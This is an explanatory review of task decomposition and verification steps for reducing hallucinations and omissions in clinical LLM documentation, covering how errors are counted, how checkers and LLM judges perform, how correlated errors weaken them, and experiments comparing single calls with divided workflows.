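# Dividing clinical AI work into checked steps to reduce hallucination

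## Hallucination in clinical text, and what a workflow with checks looks like

A large language model (LLM) writes text by predicting what is likely to come next, one fragment at a time. Clinicians use LLMs to draft consultation notes, summarise hospital stays and answer medical questions. The drafts are fluent and mostly right. But they can contain what researchers call hallucinations, such as an examination that nobody performed or a dose ten times the correct one, and these errors read just like the correct text around them.

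One proposed remedy is task decomposition, in which developers split the job into smaller steps, each with its own model call, tool or program, instead of asking the model for the whole document at once. A checker inspects the output of one step before the next step uses it. The checker can be a few lines of code, a search of the patient's record, another model or a doctor. How well this works depends heavily on what counts as a hallucination, and researchers do not agree on that.

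### False, unsupported and missing

According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), researchers first used "hallucination" for text that was unfaithful to a given source, and later also used it for text that was untrue about the world. *CuraView* (2026) describes a system for checking hospital discharge summaries. It distinguishes factual hallucinations, which contradict established knowledge, from faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with the source document. The system targets only faithfulness hallucinations, because a program can compare a sentence with one patient's record far more directly than with all medical knowledge.

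A statement can match the model's input and still be wrong. For example, rofecoxib is a painkiller whose maker withdrew it in 2004 over heart risks. An LLM answer that recommends it today is bad advice, even if every word matches a 2003 guideline in the input. A summary can also contain something true that its source doesn't mention.

Facts that don't appear in the earlier notes are very common in summaries by doctors. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) took 200 admissions from MIMIC-III, a research database of hospital records. They split the physicians' discharge summaries into 33,522 single facts and used an LLM to look for each one in the earlier notes from the same stay. The LLM found support for only 18.8% of them, compared with 65.4% and 63.5% of the facts in summaries that two LLMs wrote from those notes. The physicians had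 also talked to the patient, drawn inferences and made decisions on the day of discharge, and the LLM may have missed some support in the notes, so the 18.8% figure doesn't show that they made up the rest. But a checker that treats every fact missing from the notes as wrong would reject most of what these physicians wrote.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of real errors. Emergency doctors compared 100 summaries by GPT-4, a 2023 model, with the clinician notes it had summarized. One summary reported a positive result for the HINTS exam, a bedside test of eye movements that helps to tell a stroke from an inner-ear problem, when the result was negative. Williams and colleagues called this an inaccuracy because the note contained the correct result. They used "hallucination" only for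 information with no counterpart in the note, such as tenderness over the carotid artery, or follow-up with rheumatology and neurology that nobody had arranged. Most other definitions count both kinds of error as hallucinations.

Some errors report a real finding but assign it to the wrong time or the wrong side of the body. In *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a study from a Japanese hospital, 12 of the 19 hallucinations were mostly earlier assessment values that the model gave as current. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, which covers reports of stroke procedures, 45% of all hallucinations gave the wrong side for a blood vessel.

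An omission is a clinically relevant fact missing from the text. For example, one GPT-4 summary in the emergency study left out a concern about a Tylenol overdose. Omissions need a separate count because a reader can confirm that every sentence in a summary is correct and still not learn what is missing.

### How the counting changes the rate

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina et al., 2026), a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The range is partly due to differences in models and tasks, and partly to the choice of denominator. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* (Su, Wang et al., 2026) reports rates by content and by note for the same 327 nursing notes. On average, 2.51% of a note's content lacked support in the reference transcript,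 but 7.95% of the notes contained at least one unsupported claim. If one system's rate is measured by content and another's by note, two systems of equal quality could appear to differ threefold.

Counting by the fact requires someone to decide where one fact ends and the next begins. An atomic fact is the smallest self-contained statement that can be checked alone, but "no fever, cough or chest pain" might be one such statement or three. Four LLMs split more than 2,000 clinical notes into facts for the *FactEHR* dataset (2024). Their counts differed by as much as 2.6-fold per sentence, according to *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026).

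The definition of hallucination matters at least as much. Eceizabarrena-Matxinandiarena, Frutos-Reoyo and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality*, audited ten rehabilitation discharge reports phrase by phrase. They used a middle category, "deduction", for things the notes did not state but a clinician could reasonably infer. In the eight reports by GPT-5.2, hallucinations made up 4.5% of phrases, or 27% with deductions included. In the two reports by humans, the figures were 22.6% and 33.7%, although two reports are too few to say much about doctors.

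Other studies define hallucination differently. *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems*, which covers advice about heart failure, counts a whole answer as hallucinated if it contains one clinically meaningful statement that the evidence does not support. *Application of Large Language Models in Complex Clinical Cases* counts hallucinations by case. *Can Artificial Intelligence Support Patient Education in Scabies?* counts only fabricated references, so a model that gave dangerous advice with genuine citations would have a hallucination rate of zero.

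### Errors in 450 consultation notes

The 1.47% figure is also the main result of a study in *npj Digital Medicine* in which doctors read every sentence. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to write 450 notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. They ran 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each, changing the prompt or the workflow between experiments.

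Fifty doctors reviewed the notes, two to each note. They compared the note with its transcript and marked as a hallucination any sentence that had no evidence in the transcript. They also marked each clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that the note had left out. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

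The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences, and 84 of these (44%) were major. They found omissions for 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), and 286 of these (16.7%) were major. Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination was much more likely than an omission to be serious. But omissions were more common, averaging 3.8 per note compared with 0.4 hallucinated sentences, and major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one.

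Williams and colleagues found hallucinations in 42% of their summaries, compared with 1.47% of sentences in the consultation notes, but the two results are probably much closer than these figures. If each of the 191 hallucinated sentences had fallen in a different consultation note, 42% of the notes would have contained one. Presumably some notes had several, so the true share is lower, and the tasks were different. In Williams and colleagues' GPT-4 emergency summaries, 15 of the 48 hallucinations that reviewers categorised came from the model filling in words that had been redacted to protect privacy.

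Fabrications made up 43% of the hallucinations in the consultation notes. Another 30% were negations, where the note denied a clinically relevant fact. The rest mixed unrelated topics (17%) or supplied a cause that nobody had stated (10%). Major hallucinations appeared most often in the plan (21%), where the next clinician looks for instructions, followed by the assessment (10.5%) and the symptoms (5.2%). Williams and colleagues also found that hallucinations and inaccuracies were concentrated in the plan.

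GPT-4 is several generations old, and all the authors worked for Tortus AI, which sells software of this kind. A bigger problem is that the 1.47% figure averages over good and bad set-ups. One of the better prompts produced a single major hallucination across 25 notes, while a different experiment produced 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the study's total.

In the experiment that went badly, the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. This produced 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions, compared with 4 and 24 for a structured prompt that went straight to the note. The experiment covered only one model and 25 notes, but its result counts against the expectation that dividing the work helps by itself. It also fits the idea that much of the benefit has to come from the checks between steps.

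### One discharge summary, step by step

A discharge summary tells the clinicians who take over the patient's care what happened in hospital and what should happen next. It usually covers diagnoses, the course of the stay, medicines, allergies and test results. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* describes how one clinician often has to assemble it from admission notes, ward-round entries, operation notes and laboratory results, in records that are about 80% free text.

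In this invented case, an 84-year-old woman who takes the blood thinner apixaban at 5 mg twice a day is admitted to hospital with pneumonia. On day three her kidney function worsens and the ward team halves the apixaban dose. She recovers. On her last morning in hospital, a doctor tells her to have her kidneys tested again in a week but does not write this down.

**Extracting facts.** A model or search program pulls the relevant facts out of the record. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* does this with a fixed set of questions for each disease and links the key details to the source documents. If the record is too long to use whole, the system can use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches the passages relevant to a question and has the model answer from them. This ties the answer to real text if the search finds the right passages.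 For this patient, the extraction step should return both apixaban doses, with their dates.

**Drafting.** MedAgentBrief, the workflow that Grolleau and colleagues built at Stanford, starts from the admission note and the final progress note. It then adds the important information from the remaining progress notes in date order, tagging each new statement with its source note. *LCDS* (2025) describes a system that instead constrains the draft with logical rules for each field of the summary.

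The draft for this patient might list apixaban 5 mg twice daily, mention a cardiology appointment that nobody made, and leave out the kidney trouble.

**Dividing the draft.** Another model call splits the draft into atomic facts. Dua and colleagues instruct their model to break up sentences that contain several facts but to preserve negations, expressions of uncertainty, values and dates. If the model drops "possible" from "possible pneumonia", it introduces an error that was not in the draft.

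**Checking each statement.** Dua and colleagues built a procedure to evaluate summaries after they are written. A model compares a statement with the notes and returns 1 if the notes fully support it and 0 if they do not. The model receives long notes in chunks, and support from any one chunk is enough. The cardiology appointment fails this test, but the apixaban dose passes because the admission note does list 5 mg.

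The omitted kidney problem also passes, because the draft contains no statement about it to check. To catch it, the workflow has to compare in the other direction, listing the facts in the record and checking whether the draft covers each one. *FactEHR* includes test pairs for both directions. A workflow that checks only what the draft contains can reduce hallucinations but leave every omission in place, or create more omissions by deleting whatever it cannot confirm.

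**Revising.** The system then rewrites the passages that failed the check. *AgenticSum* (2026) describes a system that changes only the weakly supported passages. A rewritten sentence is new model output, so it should be checked again.

The checking loop stops when every statement passes or after a set number of rounds, and the workflow then hands the draft to a person, along with any remaining doubts. Both *AgenticSum* and *LCDS* leave the final decision to a clinician. The LCDS software links each sentence to the part of the record it came from, so the clinician can compare the two and edit. In the invented case, only the doctor who spoke to the patient, or someone who asks that doctor, can add the repeat kidney test.

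A programmer can fix the order of these steps in advance. If the model itself plans, calls software tools and acts over several steps, the system is called an agent, though the distinction is blurry in practice. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in medicine*, reviewed 557 studies using a broad definition that included any goal-directed, multistep system that breaks down tasks, uses tools or revises its work in response to feedback. Most of the evidence they found came from public benchmarks, simulations, old datasets and small expert panels. Chaining steps together can also spread errors. Zhi, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinventing Clinical Dialogue*, note that early medical dialogue systems were built as a sequence of modules, and a failure in one affected all the modules after it.

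### What each kind of checker can detect

A checker's sensitivity is the share of real errors it flags, its specificity is the share of correct statements it passes, and its precision is the share of its flags that point to real errors. When errors are rare, even a good checker mostly flags correct text. Suppose 20 of 1,000 statements are wrong. A checker that flags 18 of the 20 errors and passes 931 of the 980 correct statements has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It also raises 49 false alarms, so only 18 of its 67 flags point to real errors, a precision of 27%.

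A deterministic rule is ordinary code that always gives the same result for the same input. In the invented case, a rule that compares each dose in the summary with the latest medication order would catch the apixaban error. Rules also work well for checking format. For example, the nursing system of Su and colleagues verifies the structure of each note after the model writes it. But a rule covers only what its programmers foresaw, and it needs data in a predictable form. A rule that tests only whether a dose is in range will accept a plausible dose of the wrong drug.

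Checking statements against the source is the natural way to catch invented ones. But the check depends on the quality of the source, and Grolleau and colleagues point out that health records can be noisy or out of date. If the search misses the relevant passage, a true statement looks unsupported. And as the apixaban example shows, a statement can match one passage and still be wrong because a later passage overrides it.

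An LLM checker can recognize that "afebrile" in the notes supports "no fever" in the summary, which a rule that only compares words would miss. But it can also make mistakes, and it may tend to make them on the same cases as the model that wrote the summary, a problem researchers call correlated errors. The risk is clearest when the same model does both jobs. Su and colleagues used GPT-4o both to write their nursing notes and to score them for hallucinations, which is a reason to treat their 2.51% figure with some caution. Khoruzhaya and colleagues ask anyone who uses an LLM as a judge to report how well it agrees with human assessors.

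Several models can vote instead. Grolleau and colleagues had a jury of ten LLMs judge whether each summary contained three key facts that a physician had picked for that patient. They compared the majority verdict with that of seven physicians, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. On summaries from the GPT-4o version of their workflow, the jury reached 81%, against 67% for a single physician compared with the other six. When a different model wrote the summaries, the jury's lead shrank to two points. Voting corrects mistakes made by a few models, but not mistakes that most of them share. This jury also checked only for the facts the physician had listed, so it could not detect other omissions, and its task did not include looking for fabricated statements elsewhere in the summary.

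Clinicians are the only checkers who may know things that never reached the record. They can also tell a reasonable inference from a wild one, which the other methods do badly. But that kappa of 67% shows that one doctor is not a gold standard, even on the simple question of whether a summary mentions a given fact. Clinicians' time is also limited. The model-written summaries in the study by Dua and colleagues held 50 to 60 facts each on average, and tracing each one through the notes of a hospital stay is much of the work the draft was meant to save.

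## The arithmetic of errors across steps and checks

An answer can easily contain an error even when each of its statements is very likely to be right. Suppose an answer has n statements, each wrong with probability p, and that an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. All n statements are right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

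If there are seven statements and each is wrong 6% of the time, this comes to 1 − 0.94⁷, or 35% of answers.

Now suppose a checker catches a share s of the errors (its sensitivity) and the workflow corrects everything the checker catches. Each statement then stays wrong with probability p(1 − s), and the chance of an error somewhere in the answer falls to

1 − (1 − p(1 − s))ⁿ

In an experiment on medical answers, a check caught 44% of errors. A check with that catch rate leaves an error in 21% of these answers, while one that catches 90% leaves an error in 4% of them. Errors are more likely to remain in longer texts. Even the 90% check leaves an error in 26% of texts with 50 statements, about the size of a model-written discharge summary.

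The basic case for dividing clinical work is that a checker can judge a single dose much more easily than a whole summary, and can stop an error before later steps build on it. But the benefit depends on s, because without a check, each extra model call only adds another chance of error.

Real errors also tend to cluster. If a model misreads one laboratory result, several sentences may repeat the mistake. In the extreme case, where the seven statements are either all wrong or all right, only 6% of answers contain an error.

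In the second formula, s should be the checker's sensitivity to the errors that this particular writer makes. Developers often know only the checker's general accuracy, which applies here only if the writer and checker make errors independently.

### False alarms and bad corrections

Errors that the checker flags make up a share ps of all statements. Correct statements that it flags by mistake make up (1 − p)(1 − c), where c is its specificity. The precision, or the share of flags that point to real errors, is therefore

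ps / (ps + (1 − p)(1 − c))

If 6% of statements are wrong, 53% of the statements flagged by a checker with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity will be actual errors. That share falls to 21% if only 1.47% of statements are wrong, as in the GPT-4 consultation notes. The same checker's flags therefore become less reliable as the writer makes fewer errors. For half of the flags to be correct at the 1.47% error rate, specificity would have to be about 98.7%. At 95% specificity, an error-free summary of 50 statements gets 2.5 false alarms on average.

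A clinician who sees a false alarm loses some time. An automated workflow may rewrite the correct sentence and get it wrong. Let r be the share of caught errors that the revision fixes, and h the share of wrongly flagged statements that it spoils. The error rate after revision is

p(1 − sr) + (1 − p)(1 − c)h

Suppose the revision step fixes 80% of the wrong statements it receives and spoils 10% of the correct ones. With the same checker and a starting error rate of 6%, 2.15% of statements end up wrong, compared with 0.6% if every revision were perfect. If the starting error rate is only 0.5%, revision raises it to 0.64%.

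Deleting flagged statements instead would avoid new false ones, but at the cost of 5% of the correct statements.

### Models that check their own work

The easiest checker to set up is the model that wrote the text. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tested one such method with Llama 65B, an early open model. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to check its facts, answers those questions, and then rewrites the draft. If the draft lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, the model writes a question about where she was born, answers "Chicago", and removes her from the list.

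The method relies on models answering narrow questions more accurately than they write long texts. When Llama 65B listed people of a given profession born in a given city, about 17% of the names were right, but it correctly answered about 70% of individual questions about those names. The method raised the share of supported facts in short biographies from 55.9% to 71.4%. The best version answered each question in a separate call without the draft, because a model that could see its draft tended to repeat the hallucinations in it.

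Checking also removed some correct material. In the lists of people, the average number of wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68, and the average number of correct names fell from 0.59 to 0.38. The second drop is more than a third of the correct names, though Dhuliawala and colleagues call it relatively small. The biographies lost a smaller share of their correct material, perhaps half a supported fact each.

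Chain-of-verification, in this form, used no outside information. The same year, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that self-correction without such information can lower accuracy. Some earlier successes had used the answer key to stop revision once the system had the right answer. With the key, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9% to 84.3% on school maths problems. Without it, two rounds of self-correction lowered GPT-3.5's score to 74.7% and GPT-4's from 95.5% to 89.0%. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round, largely because it replaced right answers with wrong ones. On the maths problems, a debate between copies of a model scored 83.0% using nine responses, while a simple majority vote over nine separate responses scored 88.2%.

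Newer models do better, at least where the answer is easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models revise their answers without outside help. On logic puzzles where a model can test a proposed solution directly, revision removed 66% of the errors on average, and no model turned more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. Revision was less reliable on harder reasoning questions. On one multiple-choice set, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. For Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model, the figures were 4.0% and 2.9%. Stav and colleagues did not test summarisation, but comparing a dose with a medication order is presumably closer to the puzzles than judging a diagnosis is.

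A stronger model is not always better at finding its own errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one did, and suggests that the mistakes a strong model still makes are deeper and harder to undo. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that models often favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning. As models get stronger, they become worse at checking themselves and better at checking models from other families.

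Models miss their own errors partly because of how the workflow presents the text. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, planted a wrong claim in a model's reasoning and then showed the model the same claim as a user's message, a software tool's output or a stored memory. Llama 3.3 70B never explicitly rejected a false calculation in its own reasoning, but it rejected 87% of them when they were presented as stored memories. Relabelling the claim significantly increased explicit rejections in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. The tests were small, with 30 cases each, and the final answers did not become more accurate, because the models often worked out the right value without mentioning the wrong one. Still, presenting a draft to the checker as somebody else's document takes almost no extra work.

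A model may catch some of its own errors even when the check relies on its memory, because models are often better at recognising a fact than at producing it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked GPT 5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. It gave the right score half the time. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones.

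In the same experiments, Davidson and colleagues trained small open models on invented facts and then on updated versions of them. The models gave the new answer to open questions, but when asked to verify an answer, they accepted both the new one and the old one. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 had a milder form of this problem with weekly music charts. A clinical checker with the same weakness might approve a withdrawn drug or a superseded guideline. More reasoning effort did not improve overall verification accuracy, and it made the OpenAI models more likely to accept both true and false statements.

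The obvious remedy is to use outside information. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that chain-of-verification without it can confirm wrong answers in specialised fields. Another option is to train the model to verify its own facts. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) reports that this reduced wrong answers with little loss of correct ones, whereas the comparison methods reduced errors mainly by declining to answer.

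### When writer and checker make the same mistakes

Suppose a writer gets 60 of 1,000 statements wrong, and a checker misjudges 100 of the 1,000, making it 90% accurate overall. How much the checker helps depends on how many of the writer's 60 errors it misjudges. The table assumes that the workflow corrects every error the checker catches and that false alarms do no harm. The correlation between the writer's and the checker's mistakes is 0 when they are unrelated and would be 1 if they were identical.

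| Writer's errors that the checker misses | Correlation | Sensitivity | Seven-statement answers left with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 60 | 0 | 90% | 4% |
| 20 of 60 | 0.20 | 67% | 13% |
| 40 of 60 | 0.48 | 33% | 25% |
| 60 of 60 | 0.76 | 0% | 35% |

In the last row the check achieves nothing, although the checker is as accurate as in the first.

*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) explains that a mix of easy and hard cases is enough to make the writer and checker tend to err on the same statements, even if neither copies the other. Suppose one statement in ten is hard. The writer is wrong on 51% of the hard statements and 1% of the easy ones, while the checker is wrong on 55% and 5%. Overall, they are wrong 6% and 10% of the time, as before. Even if their errors are unrelated within each group, the checker catches only just over half of the writer's errors,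 because most of those errors are on hard statements, where the checker is also often wrong.

*Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026) reports the same pattern in an experiment that put 20 prompts to eight LLM classifiers, 100 times each. The classifiers' answers to any one prompt varied independently, but their answers were correlated across prompts. Repeating a check averages out the checker's random errors but leaves it just as likely to fail on the hard cases.

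Different models often make many of the same errors, which limits how well one can check another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. An LLM checker will approve a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, and the study found that LLM judges overrated models weaker than themselves for this reason.

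Adding more checkers helps less than their number suggests. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This is close to what a checker does when it compares a summary with the notes. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Even when the nine were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time, and the best single judge did about as well as the majority vote or better. Kohli deliberately included many items on which human annotators disagreed, so these error rates are probably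 higher than they would be for plain clinical facts.

The strongest models share more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), LLM judges chose the better of two responses. Five small open models, each with two different prompts, had an average error correlation of 0.21. The average was 0.56 for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, although they come from three companies and were each right 91–93% of the time. At an error rate of 8%, a correlation of 0.56 means that when one judge is wrong, a second is also wrong about 60% of the time. The overlap between a writer and its checker could differ from the overlap between two judges, but if it were similar, the checker in the table would miss most of the writer's errors.

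Some of the overlap in errors may come from the answer key, since judges that answer an item correctly are all marked wrong if the key is wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of judge model erred in the same places, and it lists disagreement among the human raters as a possible reason, along with shared training and overly literal reading. Wrong answer keys are less of a problem in forecasting, where events determine the correct answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

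It is also hard to predict which cases the models will get wrong. Kohli sorted items by how much people disagreed about them, but this explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would achieve. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult each item was for the small models, and on their main dataset the correlation among the strong models hardly changed. So a workflow probably can't find the risky statements by asking a person or a cheaper model which ones look difficult.

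Mixing strong and weak judges makes their errors more independent. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, adding five small models to six strong ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% on their own. In one simulation of agents that write into medical records, a more capable checker did not help. It may be more useful to give the checker different evidence, such as the medication orders when the writer worked from the notes.

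### Errors that later steps inherit

Suppose the extraction step in the apixaban case returns only the old dose of 5 mg. The draft repeats that dose, and a checker that compares the draft with the extracted facts finds a match. A second checker using the same facts would also miss the error. Only a check against the original record can catch it.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how far such errors spread. They built six kinds of multi-agent workflow, including a simple chain, a vote and a debate, using three Qwen models, and tested them on questions that require facts from several documents. When they put false information into the input that all the agents shared, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, averaged over the six workflows. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. The largest model was the most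 accurate on clean inputs, but its accuracy still fell by 21 to 33 points when the shared input contained errors.

The arrangement of the agents made a big difference to accuracy. Leaving aside the smallest of the newer-generation comparisons, the effect was clearest in the 14-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh, where agents exchange messages widely, but only from 34% to 28% in a workflow with rounds of feedback.

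Yu and colleagues predicted this damage by running each workflow with and without a planted error and measuring how much of the difference each agent passed on. They combined these measurements along the path to the final answer. In the simplest case, if one agent passes on half of an error's effect and the next passes on half of what it receives, a quarter reaches the end. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a model that ignored the steps in between.

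The same measurements can show where help is most useful. Giving retrieved documents to one well-chosen agent raised accuracy by an average of 19 points over no retrieval and increased the amount of text processed by 16%. Giving them to every agent required processing far more text and was slightly less accurate on the largest model.

Deciding where to place checks is a similar problem, because checking everything is expensive. Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Sherlock*, found that a single check could multiply a step's cost by up to 53 and its running time by up to 29, and that some checks lowered accuracy. To find where checks would help most, they introduced faults into more than 100 reasoning, maths and coding workflows by altering an agent's instructions, removing some of its context or replacing its output. They then measured how much worse the final result became.

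Faults in the last step did the most damage because no later step could correct them. Faults in the first step came second, because a misread instruction affects everything that follows. Later steps often corrected faults in the middle steps, except in those that combined many inputs. The number of steps that depended on an output made little difference. Ro and colleagues therefore check the last step, then the first, then the middle steps with the most inputs, until the budget runs out. This method, combined with a program that picks a suitable type of check for each step, raised accuracy by an average of 18.3% over workflows with no checks.

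Their system also saves time by starting the next step while a check is still running, and it discards the later work if the check fails. In a hospital, this would be safe only for steps that can be undone, such as drafting. An agent can't simply take back a prescription it has already sent.

The main model in these tests had only 8 billion parameters, and most of the tasks had one final answer that a later step could correct. A discharge summary passes many facts from the middle steps directly to the reader. No later calculation would expose a wrong dose among them, so the middle steps probably need more checking in clinical work than this ranking suggests.

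## Experiments comparing a single model call with divided work

Researchers have compared divided work with a single model call on several health tasks, and the divided system often did better. But it often also had information or constraints that the single call lacked, such as clinical guidelines, search results or a fixed list of answers, so the experiments are weaker evidence for division than they first appear. Major hallucinations increased when Asgari and colleagues split the writing of consultation notes into two steps without adding a check.

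### Keeping tasks apart

Models tend to lose accuracy as their prompts fill with irrelevant material. In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026) tested whether separate model calls avoid this. They gave four models batches of 5 to 80 small jobs. Each job was to find a cancer abstract in an index of PubMed, copy fields from a discharge note or calculate a dose. In one set-up, a single agent received the whole batch and all the software tools. In the other, an orchestrator (a controller that hands out work) sent each job to its own worker, which had one tool.

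Pooled over the four models, the single agent got 73.1% of the jobs right in batches of five and 16.6% in batches of eighty. The accuracy of the orchestrated workers fell much less, from 90.6% to 65.3%.

With GPT-4.1-mini, the strongest model, the single agent and the orchestrated workers both scored 96% on batches of five. On batches of eighty, the workers scored 91.4% and the single agent scored 33.9%. At that size, the single agent processed about 49,000 tokens (word fragments) per job, up from 5,000 in the smallest batches, while the orchestrated workers stayed at around 750.

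These figures measure accuracy under load, not hallucination specifically. A program compared each answer with one correct string, so it treated an invented dose, a missing dose and a correct dose in the wrong format as the same error. Many large single-agent batches on Llama-2-70B and Qwen-3-8B also stopped early without producing usable output.

The jobs in a batch were unrelated, and a hospital has no need to put eighty of them in one prompt. Klang and colleagues did not test a simple loop that calls the model once per job, which would keep the jobs apart just as well and might have been more accurate than the orchestrator. Each worker handled one job regardless of batch size, so the workers should have been about as accurate in large batches as in small ones. The drop in accuracy from 90.6% to 65.3% presumably came from the orchestrator, which had to route more jobs and merge more answers.

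A diagnosis is different because its parts all concern the same patient. In *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five open models look for seven warning signs of a dangerous headache, such as a stiff neck or a very sudden onset, in 90 published cases. They varied the division of work and the prompts separately. Either one call covered all seven signs, or an orchestrator sent the case to specialist agents, one per sign. The prompts either only asked about the signs or also gave definitions and criteria from clinical guidelines.

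Wu and colleagues scored the results with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and sensitivity. The table gives the average F1 across the five models.

| Instructions | One call for all signs | One agent per sign |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Guideline criteria | 0.51 | 0.58 |

With plain questions, dividing the work lowered the scores of four of the five models. Adding the criteria to a single call lowered all five scores. But once the models had the criteria, dividing the work raised all five. A likely reason is that a single prompt has to include all seven sets of criteria, while a specialist agent's prompt needs only one.

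The closest thing to a hallucination in this task is reporting a warning sign that the patient does not have. On average, about 42% of the signs reported by the specialist agents with guideline criteria were wrong, compared with 51% for a single call with plain questions. Wu and colleagues consider even their best F1 score, 0.605, too low for clinical use. All their cases were headaches with an underlying disease, but most headaches in primary care are harmless, so false alarms would probably be more common there.

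Dividing the work also created a new kind of failure. The orchestrator sometimes chose a specialist agent and then failed to call it, especially when the model was small. Wu and colleagues fixed this with ordinary code that compares the chosen agents with those that ran and starts any that are missing.

### Guideline steps and fixed answers

Hallucinations became less common in a study of stroke treatment. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, used 1,776 past cases from two hospitals, 144 published case reports and a smaller set of new patients. Six open models had to recommend a clot-dissolving drug, a procedure to remove the clot or standard medical care, or conclude that the patient had not had a stroke caused by a clot.

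On their own, the models answered in free text. In the divided version, DeepSeek-R1 first summarised the case. The model under test then worked through four diagnostic steps, which specialists had condensed from treatment guidelines, and picked one of four fixed options.

Averaged over the six models, the share of cases with at least one hallucination fell from 33.6% with a single call to 20.6% with divided work. The share with at least one omission also fell, from 38.5% to 24.5%, so the models did not avoid false statements merely by leaving more out. Correct treatment choices rose from about 61% to 72%. With DeepSeek-R1 as the model under test, the divided version still hallucinated in 10.9% of cases and left something out in 14.7%.

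The system had no separate checker, so something else must have caused the improvement. Yan and colleagues compared versions with different parts to measure how much each part improved the accuracy of treatment choices. The guideline steps added 6.3 percentage points, the fixed options added 3.8, and the separate summary added 0.6. Only the summary clearly needs its own model call, since a developer could put the steps and options into a single prompt. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from better instructions.

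The best combination also depends on the task. When the models classified the cause of the stroke, the summary raised scores by 4.1 points and the fixed options lowered them by 5.1. The study tested GPT-4o only on the published case reports. With the full system, it chose the right treatment more often (75.0%, up from 65.3%) but classified the cause correctly less often (48.6%, down from 52.1%).

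This breakdown covers only accuracy, and hallucinations may have dropped for different reasons. The structured answers may have been shorter, and Yan and colleagues counted hallucinations by case, which favours short answers. If errors are independent and equally likely in every statement, 44% fewer statements would be enough to lower the rate from 33.6% to 20.6%. But shorter answers would normally leave out more, and omissions fell too.

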